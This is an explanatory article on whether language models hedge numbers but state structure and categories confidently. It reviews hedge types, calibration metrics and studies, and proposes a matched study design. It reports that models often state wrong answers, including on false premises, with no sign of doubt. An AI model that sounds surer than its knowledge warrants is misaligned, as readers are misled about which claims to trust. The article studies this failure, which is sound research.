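# Why language models may hedge numbers but state structure and categories confidently

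## The pattern, the types of claim and the meaning of a hedge

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, over and over, which word or piece of a word should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many people use them to look up facts. Some of those facts arrive with a qualification ("about", "probably", "I believe") and others arrive flat. Linguists call the qualifying words hedges. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a water regulator and gets this answer, which is invented:

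> The Velmark Water Authority is a regulatory agency that dates from around 1974. It has roughly 3,000 employees and four divisions. Since the agency merged with the Coastal Board, its laboratories have reported to the inspections division.

The sentence has two hedges, "around" and "roughly", and both apply to numbers. The other claims have no hedge, though any of them could be as wrong as the headcount, and some of those errors would be more serious. If the authority actually had 2,700 employees, that would change little about the description, but if it had never merged with another body, the description would get its history wrong.

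| Words in the answer | Claim type | Wording the hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|
| "dates from around 1974" | Date | Hedged |
| "roughly 3,000 employees" | Quantity | Hedged |
| "is a regulatory agency" | Category | Plain |
| "four divisions" | Structure, and also a count | Plain |
| "its laboratories have reported to the inspections division" | Structure | Plain |
| "its merger with the Coastal Board" | Relation, with an existence claim built in | Plain |

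The hypothesis is that language models habitually hedge numbers but state structure and categories confidently. Nobody appears to have counted hedges by claim type in any model's output, and the pattern has no established name.

### The types of claim

To check the sentence, a fact-checker splits it into atomic claims, single statements that can be looked up one at a time. A quantity claim gives an amount, and a date claim gives a time. A category claim identifies what kind of thing something is, for example that the authority is a regulatory agency rather than a state-owned company. A structural claim describes an organisation's parts, how many there are and who reports to whom. A relation claim links two separate things, as the merger links the authority and the Coastal Board.

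Existence claims are harder to spot, because writers often assume them without asserting them. In *Hedges*, a paper on the logic of vague words, the linguist George Lakoff (1973) uses the standard test for such assumptions, by which one statement presupposes another if both the statement and its denial entail it. "The present king of France is bald" presupposes a king, and so does the denial that he is bald. Similarly, "The laboratories have reported to the inspections division since the merger" presupposes a merger, and so does its denial. Adding "I think" to the start of that sentence casts doubt on the reporting line but not on the merger.

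Some claims belong to two types. "Four divisions" is a count, but it also describes the organisation chart, and if the number is wrong the chart is wrong, so it makes sense to treat it as structural. "Around 40 local offices" is closer to a quantity, since nobody's picture of the authority depends on whether there are 38. "The 2009 merger" would combine a date with an existence claim, and "a mid-sized agency" is a category that implies a quantity. Anyone testing the hypothesis has to classify such claims before looking at the wording. Otherwise they could easily class every hedged count as a quantity and every plain one as structure, which would make the pattern true by construction.

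### Approximators and shields

Lakoff brought the word "hedge" into linguistics for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". His main examples were categories, not numbers. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider had asked people to rank animals by how closely they matched the ideal bird. The ranking was fairly orderly, with robins at the top, penguins well down and bats near the bottom. Lakoff concluded that things belong to categories by degree. He used fuzzy set theory, in which a thing belongs to a set to some degree between 0 and 1, and treated a sentence as true to the same degree. A hedge changes the function that assigns these degrees. For example, "a penguin is sort of a bird" is true or close to true, while "a robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin is too good an example of a bird.

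Other hedges specify which criteria for a category count. On Lakoff's analysis, "technically" means that a thing meets the definition but lacks something else that matters. Richard Nixon was technically a Quaker, for example, but lacked the religious and ethical views expected of Quakers. A writer could qualify the category claim in the Velmark sentence by calling the authority "technically" or "essentially" a regulatory agency. If models leave such claims unhedged, it is not because English lacks suitable words.

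The distinction that matters most for the hypothesis is between approximators and shields. It comes from *On hedging in physician-physician discourse* (Prince, Frader and Bosk, 1982), a study of doctors talking to one another in a paediatric intensive-care unit. Markkanen and Schröder summarise it in their survey *Hedging*. An approximator makes the content less precise, as in "His feet were sort of blue". A shield leaves the content unchanged but weakens the speaker's commitment to it, as in "I think his feet were blue". Shields can also pass responsibility for a claim to somebody else. *You might think about slightly revising the title* (2023), a study of hedges in peer tutoring, calls these attribution shields, and a chatbot's "according to its website" would be one.

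Not everybody accepts the division. Markkanen and Schröder side with the linguist John Skelton, who thought it sustainable "only in the abstract", and the tutoring study cites research in which students used "kind of" and "I think" for much the same purpose, to avoid embarrassment if they were wrong. The objection is fair as an account of why people hedge, but the division still matters for checking facts because the two kinds of hedge affect differently whether a claim counts as true. If the authority has 3,100 employees, "about 3,000" is true, but "I think it has exactly 3,000" is false, even though "I think" signals doubt.

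A number can also signal approximation without a hedge word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, notes that people say 50 when they mean 47 and that listeners usually take round numbers loosely, whereas 52 implies precision. By that convention, readers would take "3,000 employees" as slightly approximate but "four divisions" as exact.

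### Training and calibration

A model learns its wording in two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The model learns facts this way, along with how people phrase them, including where they write "roughly". The resulting model is good at continuing documents but is not yet an assistant.

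The developer then tunes the model. Instruction tuning trains it on example requests with suitable answers. Preference training adjusts it towards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. Both stages can change how often the model hedges and which words it uses, but neither directly requires it to put its hedges on the claims most likely to be wrong.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Calibration is separate from knowledge. A model that makes its claims with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is well calibrated, even though it is wrong 40% of the time.

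Good calibration overall can hide bad calibration by claim type. Take 200 claims that a model holds at 80%, half of them quantities and half structural. If 90 of the quantities and 70 of the structural claims are true, then 160 of the 200 are true, exactly the 80% that calibration demands. Yet the model is underconfident about quantities and overconfident about structure. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is why an average over all answers cannot settle the matter.)

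### Internal confidence, stated confidence and wording

"Confidence" can refer to three things in a language model. Internal confidence is how strongly the model's computation favours a claim. Researchers can estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or from sampling agreement, the share of repeated answers that support the claim. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) drew twenty extra answers to each question and counted how many contradicted the original. Stated confidence is the figure or rating a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. The third is how confident the answer's wording sounds, which is what an ordinary reader sees.

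A model's consistency across repeated runs, its stated confidence and its wording can each indicate a different level of certainty about the same claim. For example, a model might produce "four divisions" in eleven runs out of twenty, give its confidence as 90% when asked, and write the claim in its answer without a hedge.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found disagreements of this sort across 23 versions of openly available models, in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated signal and the percentages they stated were the worst, with hedged wording in between. Instruction tuning made the calibration of the internal measures worse and that of the verbal ones better. In a smaller check with open-ended questions, wording did slightly better than word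 probabilities, though both were poor. These were small and medium-sized models, so the exact ranking may not carry over to the leading chatbots, but the results do show that measuring one signal is no substitute for measuring another.

Readers also have to interpret the wording. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated how confident sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. "I would say Zerxus is 6 feet in height" averaged about 62. A plain statement that two people first met in South Carolina averaged about 78, higher than a founding year introduced with "the general consensus is". These are single examples from a larger set, but they fit the intuition that readers take an unhedged sentence as fairly sure but not certain.

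Models do not necessarily use these phrases to express the same degree of confidence as people do. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability associated with each phrase when GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered a set of science questions. "I think" averaged 0.71 and "very likely" averaged 0.355, though most readers would expect "very likely" to be the higher of the two.

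### Three claims to test

The hypothesis bundles together three claims, and the evidence could support one without the others:

1. Models hedge quantities and dates more often than they hedge claims about category, structure and existence.
2. Models hedge structural claims less than the error rate of those claims warrants.
3. The difference in hedging is miscalibration, and not a sensible response to some facts being harder than others.

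Counting hedges would show whether models hedge numbers more often than structure and categories, but not whether they are wrong to do so. Headcounts change every month and sources disagree about founding years, whereas an agency's category may stay the same for decades. If models get headcounts wrong more often than categories, they should hedge headcounts more. "Roughly 3,000" may not express doubt, since a writer who knows the exact figure might still round it for a reader who doesn't need the last two digits.

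Testing the claim about structure also requires error rates, which are hard to compare because of approximators. "Roughly 3,000" counts as correct when the true number is 3,100, while "four divisions" counts as wrong when there are five. Hedging a quantity therefore lowers its measured error rate, so part of any difference in accuracy between the claim types will come from the hedges. To establish miscalibration, a researcher would have to compare claims of different types that are equally likely to be wrong and check whether the structural ones still have fewer hedges.

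No published work appears to have measured whether language models hedge numbers more than structure and categories. The closest description of the pattern is an example that Yona and colleagues made up to show how their method scores an answer assertion by assertion. In it, a model states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and then adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." The model hedges the date but not the category, but because the example is invented, it is not evidence that models write like this. When the same researchers put short factual questions to Gemini and GPT models of 2023 and 2024 with an ordinary prompt, the models produced no hedges, so if the pattern exists, it probably occurs in longer answers or later models.

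Later models do hedge in short answers, though not often. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in a version with the main subject removed. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. This general failure to signal doubt may or may not vary by type of claim, because the study breaks its results down by subject area and by how complete the question was, not by type of claim.

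One well-known case points against the hypothesis. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking a model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist, and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong, so models can state dates with no sign of doubt. However, the prompt asked for a day and month and nothing else, which left no room for "around" or "I think", so it tested abstention (declining to answer) more than hedging.

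The gap may exist partly because researchers tend to study these behaviours separately. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) observes that evaluations have generally looked at hedging, stated confidence or abstention in isolation, often on few models. How researchers define a hedge may also contribute. Sadi and colleagues give "I think" and "might" as examples of hedged wording, and put plain statements in the same category as those with "likely" or "generally". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a model to extract hedges, and the examples in the model's instructions include "probably", "unlikely" and "think". All of these are shields or close to it. A coder following either list could easily miss "roughly 3,000 employees", which is the kind of wording the hypothesis concerns.

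*An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) comes from outside chatbot research, but its scheme is closer to what a direct test would need. It treats "approximately" as a hedge and separately records whether a quantity is exact, an estimate or obscured. Applying the scheme to long answers from current models, with an added label for the type of claim, would supply the missing count of hedges for each type.

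## Measuring confidence claim by claim

Testing the hypothesis requires checking which claims are true and how confident the model is in each, as well as counting hedges. The procedure has six steps: split an answer into atomic claims, label each claim by type, check whether it is true, estimate the model's confidence in it, record any hedging, and compute calibration within each type. Researchers have automated most of these steps, but the main studies of claim-level confidence do not label claims by type.

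### Splitting, labelling and checking

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) provides the fullest example of the method. In the study, seven openly available models from 2023 and 2024, belonging to the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, wrote long answers to questions from three datasets. One asks for biographies of 500 people, another has 1,140 questions on 38 topics, and the third covers 7,917 entities that came up in real conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4o then split each answer into atomic claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search.

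Each claim has to make sense on its own, because nobody can check "It has four divisions" without knowing that "it" is the Velmark Water Authority. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) therefore have a model write claims of at most 15 words with every pronoun resolved. Automatic splitting is fairly reliable. In the atomic calibration study, researchers checked 30 samples by hand and found an error rate of 6.4%, which includes missed claims, claims split too finely and wrong verdicts on truth. That rate is tolerable for an overall average, but it would be a bigger problem when comparing types of claim if the errors fell mostly on one type. This could happen if, for example, the splitter tended to drop "since the merger" and lose the existence claim inside it.

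The person or model that labels the types should see each claim without its hedges ("The authority has 3,000 employees"), and the checker should ignore hedges too. A grading prompt in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) instructs a model to treat "I'm pretty sure it's X" and "X" as the same answer. This works for shields like this one, but approximators such as "about" need an extra rule. The simplest is to allow every number the same margin, such as 10%, whether or not the model hedged it.

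### Estimating the model's confidence

The atomic calibration study compares three main ways to estimate confidence in a claim.

The first is sampling agreement, the share of 20 new answers to the same prompt that support the claim, as judged by a second model. A variant leaves out answers that never mention the matter. Suppose eight of the 20 answers give the Velmark authority four divisions, two give it five, and ten don't mention divisions. Confidence in the claim that it has four divisions is then 8/20, or 40%, under the basic method and 8/10, or 80%, under the variant.

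The gap between those figures matters when comparing types of claim. Nearly every description of the authority would mention that it is a regulatory agency, but many would leave out its divisions, so the basic method could make the category claim look more certain just because it is more obvious to mention. Something similar happened in the study, where agreement was lowest in the middle of answers. The researchers suggest that models open and close with general statements that recur across samples, and put more varied details in between.

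For the second estimate, the researchers show the model a single claim, ask whether the claim is true or false, and read off the probability it assigns to "True". They do this both with and without the topic of the original answer in the prompt. The third estimate is the model's own rating of its confidence in the claim, from 0 to 10.

Abbasli and colleagues combine sampling agreement and a verification score in a weighted average, and choose the weight separately for each model. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) instead train a model to write out each atomic claim with a confidence figure.

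### Coding the hedge

The simplest method records only whether a claim has a hedge, so it treats "almost certainly" and "possibly" the same. Yona and colleagues instead have a judge model score each claim's decisiveness from 0 to 1, defined as the probability a reader would give the claim after seeing only the response. To test the judge, they rewrote 100 answers to include various hedging phrases, and its scores broadly agreed with a survey of how people read those phrases. They subtract the model's internal confidence from the decisiveness of its wording. If "four divisions" has a decisiveness of 1 and 55% of the model's samples support the claim, the wording is 45 percentage points too confident.

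Decisiveness captures shields well but can miss approximators. A reader of "roughly 3,000 employees" may be almost certain that the headcount is roughly 3,000, so the claim would score as decisive despite its hedge. A test of the hypothesis therefore needs to code approximators separately.

A claim-by-claim measure also needs to attach each hedge to the right claim. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* works sentence by sentence and discards any sentence with more than one hedge. On 300 samples that the researchers annotated by hand, the model that extracts the hedges found every one, and 97% of what it extracted was correct. But coding by sentence would apply the "roughly" in "It has roughly 3,000 employees and four divisions" to both claims, which would hide the difference between the hedged employee count and the unhedged claim about divisions.

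A researcher also can't use a fixed table to convert each phrase into a level of confidence. For GPT-5, the same study estimated the average internal confidence behind each hedge on one dataset and used it to predict confidence on other questions. The predictions were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. If the quantity claims came from one dataset and the structural claims from another, "probably" might stand for different levels of confidence in each.

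*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as calibrated if it enables its readers to make calibrated forecasts, which avoids the need to code hedges. In the Velmark case, a reader would see the paragraph and then assign probabilities to possible answers to "How many employees does the authority have?" and "How many divisions?" This method also accounts for approximators, since someone who has read "roughly 3,000" will spread the probability over a range of figures. The drawback is that the result depends on the reader as well as the text.

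### Three scores

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, a researcher sorts the claims into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

> ECE = sum over all bins of (share of claims in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

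Suppose 60 claims have an average confidence of 90% and 80% of them are true, while another 40 have an average confidence of 60% and 65% of them are true. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in a claim and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). A claim at 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is false, so lower is better. Giving every claim 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to grade the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

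AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. It depends only on the order of the claims, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged.

A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC. If it gives every claim 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence doesn't help find the errors. In a milder case, Abbasli and colleagues' method reached an ECE of 0.006 for GPT-4o on trivia questions, but an AUROC of 0.623.

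### Results for single claims

In the atomic calibration study, sampling agreement was the most robust estimate of confidence. Its ECE was around 10%, ranging from 6.3% to 13.7% across the seven models and three datasets, whereas the researchers give about 1% as typical of a well-calibrated model. Self-rating was more erratic. Its ECE ran from 10.6% to 44.5% on biographies, but it often beat agreement on the 38-topic dataset. With the smaller Llama 3 model, self-rating had an ECE of 3.5% there and agreement 8.5%. Agreement still separated true claims from false ones better, with an AUROC of 77.3% against 66.9%.

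Larger models' self-ratings were better calibrated than those of smaller models, but their sampling agreement was only about as well calibrated. Combining the two signals helped. On biographies by the smaller Llama 3 model, agreement alone had an ECE of 10.0% and self-rating 26.8%, while a combination that accounted for how far the two signals disagreed had an ECE of 4.1%. The variant of agreement that ignores samples that don't mention the claim had an ECE of 37.4% on the same biographies, so ignoring those samples doesn't solve the problem of obvious facts.

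Calibration was worse for single claims than for whole answers. With sampling agreement, the ECE for the same biographies was 10.0% per claim and 5.6% per answer. Some of this difference comes from averaging. The researchers compared the average confidence of an answer's claims with the share of those claims that were true. An answer with ten claims, seven of them true, and an average confidence of 70% therefore looks perfectly calibrated even if the three false claims had the highest confidence. Still, a reader relies on particular claims, so the comparison is a good reason to distrust a single score for a long answer.

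The newer work by Abbasli and colleagues includes GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and its results depend heavily on the questions. The method that did so well for GPT-4o on trivia had an ECE of 0.412 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions and false premises. Rescaling a confidence score for the whole answer gave 0.118. GPT-4o was confident in claims that were systematically wrong, so a measure built from the model's own signals was overconfident too. Cross-examination, in which one model questions another to expose contradictions, gave 0.112. If false existence claims behave like these false premises, estimates of internal confidence will be least reliable for the false claims that readers find hardest to spot.

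### How pooling hides a difference

Neither study breaks its results down by claim type, so opposite errors like those in the earlier example of 200 claims could cancel out without appearing in the overall results. Suppose a model is again 80% confident in each of 100 quantity claims and 100 structural claims, but this time gets 95 of the quantity claims and 65 of the structural claims right. The errors cancel completely, because its overall accuracy is also 80%.

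| Claims | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 95% | −15 points | 15 points | 0.07 |
| Structure | 65% | +15 points | 15 points | 0.25 |
| All 200 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

The two errors cancel when ECE is calculated over all claims together. For structural claims, the model's Brier score is no better than if it had assigned 50% confidence to every claim. Calculated separately, ECE is the same for numerical and structural claims because it ignores whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. A test of the hypothesis should therefore also report confidence minus accuracy for each type.

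In *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) use the same percentages to argue that confidence should match accuracy within groups of similar questions. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) formalises a similar standard, measuring the error at each level of confidence within each group. Neither requires a particular grouping, so claims could be grouped by type.

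Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found a real case of errors that cancel out. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and estimated its confidence from how often its sampled answers agreed. Confidence was close to accuracy overall, but the match was satisfactory for American and French people and very poor for almost all the Indian and Chinese people in the set. The researchers call the extra error caused by such hidden differences grouping loss. In the example above, replacing the 80% confidence with 95% for quantities and 65% for structure would cut the pooled Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375, a grouping loss of 0.0225.

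Their data also allow a rough comparison between a date and two relations. They report a calibration loss for each, which is lower when confidence is closer to accuracy. With Mistral-7B and sampling agreement, the loss was 1.34 for birth dates, 3.84 for the composers of songs and 9.65 for the founders of businesses. With LLaMA-7B and the same method, birth dates had the highest loss, at 33.56, compared with about 26 for each of the others. Results from two small, old models are limited evidence, but they show that the ranking of claim types can differ between models.

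Small samples can also produce gaps by chance. One hundred claims at 80% accuracy carry a margin of about 8 points either way (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100)), so the 15-point gaps in the table would be convincing but a 5-point gap would not. Dividing the claims into bins makes this worse. In a bin of ten claims that each have an 80% chance of being true, the observed accuracy misses 80% by almost ten points on average, and these misses add up because ECE ignores their direction. A type with fewer claims will therefore tend to look worse calibrated even if it isn't. It helps to use the same number of claims for each type and to put equally many in each bin, as *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) does. Claims from the same answer also tend to be wrong together, for instance when the model has confused two agencies, so the true margin is wider than the formula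 gives.

### Intervals for quantities

Marking a headcount true or false doesn't record how close it was. A researcher can instead ask the model for a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of these ranges that do contain it, so a well-calibrated model should have a coverage of about 90%. But coverage alone is easy to game. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasting, points out that a model would have perfect coverage if it always answered with an infinitely wide range.

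The interval score penalises both width and misses. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) gives the formula:

> Interval score = width + (2/ε) × distance by which the truth falls outside the interval

Here ε is the share of intervals that may miss, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval, so each unit of distance adds 20 to the score. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives 900 to 1,100 employees and the true number is 1,300. The interval is 200 wide and misses by 200, so it scores 200 + 20 × 200 = 4,200. An interval of 500 to 1,500 contains the true number, so it scores only its width, 1,000. If the true number were 1,000, both intervals would contain it, and the narrow one would score better, with 200 instead of 1,000.

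The multiplier of 20 makes an honest 90% interval the best choice. Raising the top of the interval by one employee always adds 1 to the width, but it cuts the penalty by 20 whenever the true number is above the top. The two effects balance when the chance of that is 5%. The same reasoning leaves a 5% chance that the true number is below the bottom. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) applies this score to the ranges that models give for numerical estimates. *QuantSightBench* computes it on logarithms so that proportional errors count equally, because a miss of 1,000 is huge for a small agency but trivial for an army.

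An interval score can grade a headcount estimate but not a claim like "is a regulatory agency", so it is easier to compare the two by the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If 75% of a model's 90% intervals contain the true value, the model is 15 points overconfident. The gap is the same if it states structural claims with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right.

### What can fake a difference between types

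If a researcher found that a model was overconfident about structure and underconfident about quantities, at least five factors other than claim type could explain the difference.

One is difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. If founding years are easy and reporting lines are hard, a model that treats all types of claim alike could still produce the pattern in the table. Obscurity causes a similar problem, since Chen and colleagues found that models are more overconfident about less popular subjects.

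The tolerance allowed for numbers can determine whether a model appears overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a model gives 100 headcounts, each with 80% confidence, and 50 are exactly right, 80 are within 5% of the truth and 95 are within 10%. The model is 30 points overconfident if only exact answers count, perfectly calibrated with a 5% tolerance and 15 points underconfident with a 10% tolerance. Matching rules affect other answers too. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) found that replacing a lenient text-matching rule with an exact one lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average for the same answers.

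When a question has several right answers, confidence measured by agreement between samples can be too low, because correct answers may differ. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with headache drugs. If a model correctly names the active ingredient in Tylenol in 18 of 20 samples, its measured confidence is 90%. If it is asked for any over-the-counter headache drug, it may again be right 18 times, but if six of those answers are acetaminophen and twelve are ibuprofen, its measured confidence in acetaminophen is 30%.

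They then tested the effect on 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, but its sampling agreement fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Agreement fell nearly three times as much as it did for the 8B model in the same family, probably because the larger model can produce more of the right answers. The same distortion could affect category claims, since "regulatory agency", "public body" and "government agency" may all be true of one organisation. This would make a model look less confident about categories than it is, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

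Some claims are easier to guess than others. A model that knows only that agencies usually have between three and six divisions has about a one-in-four chance of guessing the number, but almost no chance of guessing an exact headcount. Kissling and colleagues had models of up to 12 billion parameters choose among possible answers for 60 kinds of relation, such as where a person died, and found that calibration improved as the number of options increased. A category question with four plausible answers therefore can't be compared fairly with a date question that has sixty.

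The last problem is that measured confidence can depend on how researchers elicit it. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four datasets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and the verdict on its correctness fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when measuring its word probabilities. The average probability was 0.149 with a bare question and 0.732 with the prompt that had produced the answer. This change shifted the gap in expected calibration error between stated confidence and word probabilities by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the original gap of 0.304. In 8 of the 20 model-dataset combinations, it reversed which of the two was better calibrated.

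Stated confidence also has weaknesses. In the same study, models stated 11.4 points more confidence in a correct answer when it appeared in its standard form than under another accepted name, but only 5.6 points more in correct answers than in plausible wrong ones. Anyone who asked for intervals on quantities but percentage confidence on structural claims would be comparing two methods as much as two types of claim.

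### A matched design

A study that controlled for all five could run as follows.

1. Choose a few hundred organisations with reliable public records for a fixed date. For each, collect its founding year, headcount, number of local offices, number of divisions, one reporting line, its category and a past merger. Every organisation then contributes every type of claim, so obscure organisations affect all the types equally.
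2. Turn each fact into a multiple-choice question with one right answer and three plausible wrong ones. Guessing now succeeds a quarter of the time for every type, and the spacing of the numerical options sets the tolerance in advance. Put these questions to a panel of other models, and use the share that answer correctly to sort the facts into bands of difficulty.
3. Have the model under test answer the same questions, with one fixed prompt for its stated confidence and the same number of repeated samples for each. Compute confidence minus accuracy for each type within each band.
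4. Separately, ask the model for a paragraph on each organisation that covers all the facts in a random order, and say nothing about hedging or precision. This prevents it from leaving out the facts it is unsure of, and stops position from standing in for type.
5. Have one group of coders label and check the claims with the hedges removed. Have another group code approximators and shields from the original wording, without knowing which claims are true.
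6. Repeat the writing task with the correct facts in the prompt. If the model reads that an agency has 2,987 employees and still writes "roughly 3,000", it is rounding for the reader, so the hedges that remain in this condition give a baseline for style.

The main comparison is between quantities and structural claims of similar difficulty. Suppose a model gets about 70% of each type right but hedges half of its quantities and only a tenth of its structural claims. Difficulty then doesn't explain the difference. If the model also hedges far fewer quantities when it is given the facts, rounding doesn't explain it either.

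The list includes local offices to separate the effect of small numbers from the effect of structure. "Four local offices" contains the same number as "four divisions" but isn't a structural claim. If models hedge both equally rarely, the reason may be that "roughly four" sounds odd in English, in which case the confident tone would have little to do with structure.

Matching removes differences in difficulty that readers face in ordinary answers, so studies should report the unmatched results too. It also requires many claims. At around 70% accuracy, estimating the difference between two types to within 5 points takes about 650 claims of each type in every band.

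## Error rates and hedging across types of claim

Nobody appears to have run a study like this, but several researchers have covered parts of it. Some compare error rates across kinds of fact, some count hedges or refusals, and others test whether models can estimate the uncertainty of their numbers. Most of the models they tested date from 2023 to 2025.

### Error rates in short answers

Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, give the clearest comparison by type. FactNet is a large dataset that links statements in Wikidata, a database of facts that volunteers maintain, to supporting passages in Wikipedia. To find out what models know without looking anything up, the researchers drew 2,000 facts, 500 of each of four types, and turned each into a question such as "When was Albert Einstein born?". They then sorted the answers into correct, wrong and refused, after allowing for different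 date formats, units and alternative names. GPT-4o had these results on English facts:

| Type of fact | Wrong | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% | 63.4% | 2.4% |
| Relations | 31.7% | 65.8% | 2.5% |
| Quantities | 16.5% | 80.9% | 2.6% |
| Places | 12.8% | 84.8% | 2.4% |

The researchers also split the sample evenly across three groups of languages, so each row is based on about 167 questions. The gap between dates and relations could easily be due to chance. Quantities differ from both by 15 to 18 points, which is too large to be chance because the margin of error for these gaps is about 9 points.

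The hypothesis groups dates and quantities together as numbers that models hedge, but GPT-4o was wrong about dates twice as often as about quantities. If the model hedged in proportion to its errors, it would hedge dates about as often as relations, and quantities half as often.

These facts are quite different from those in the Velmark example, though. In a separate audit of their dataset, Shen and colleagues list elevations, areas and heights as typical quantities, and spouses, parents and children as typical relations. Unlike a headcount, a mountain's elevation rarely changes, so models probably get headcounts wrong more often than 16.5% of the time. The list has no divisions, reporting lines or categories, so relations between people are the nearest substitute for structural claims, though not a very close one.

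The best hedge also depends on the kind of error. Among the wrong answers, 34% confused related or similarly named things, 28% gave the wrong date for the right subject (a death date for a birth date, for example), and 24% gave a wrong value in the right unit. The other 14% had no obvious source. "Around" works well for a value that is slightly off, but if a model gives a death date as a birth date, "around" leads the reader to expect a close answer when the date is wrong by decades. A shield such as "I think" would suit that error better, and also a confusion between two agencies. So a model could hedge most of its dates and still mislead readers about how those dates might be wrong.

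GPT-4o's refusals did not rise with its errors. It gave about fourteen wrong dates for each date question it refused, but only about five wrong places for each place question it refused. It refused only about four questions of each type, too few to reveal a modest difference between types. The comparison between languages uses more data and shows the same pattern. GPT-4o's error rate nearly doubled, from 22.4% for English to 44.1% for the languages with the fewest resources, while its refusal rate rose by little more than one percentage point, to 3.5%. Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was wrong somewhat more often in every language group and refused about as rarely.

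FactNet's three categories have no place for "around 1879", however, so the data cannot show whether GPT-4o qualified its dates more than its relations.

### Error rates in biographies

Numbers did much worse in HalluEntity, a dataset of longer answers. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* They built it from 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023, which an earlier project had split into atomic claims and checked. Yeh and colleagues traced each verdict to the words responsible. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for instance, the date was right and the town was wrong, so they marked only the town. GPT-4o marked the text first, and the researchers corrected its work.

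They then used standard software to label every word by part of speech. The error rate was 36.2% for numbers, 33.6% for common nouns, 30.9% for proper nouns and 28.9% for adjectives. It was only 13.4% for people's names, probably because the prompt supplied the name of each biography's subject and ChatGPT only had to repeat it.

Quantities are among the safer facts in FactNet, but numbers have the highest error rate of these word types in HalluEntity. Most of the contradiction comes from what each study counts as a number. HalluEntity has no separate figures for dates and quantities. "March 9, 1941" contains two number words, and biographies tend to have many dates and few measurements. HalluEntity's 36.2% error rate for numbers is close to FactNet's 34.2% for dates. If three-quarters of the numbers in a text were dates and the rest were quantities, FactNet's rates would imply that about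 30% of its numbers were wrong, even though quantities were fairly reliable.

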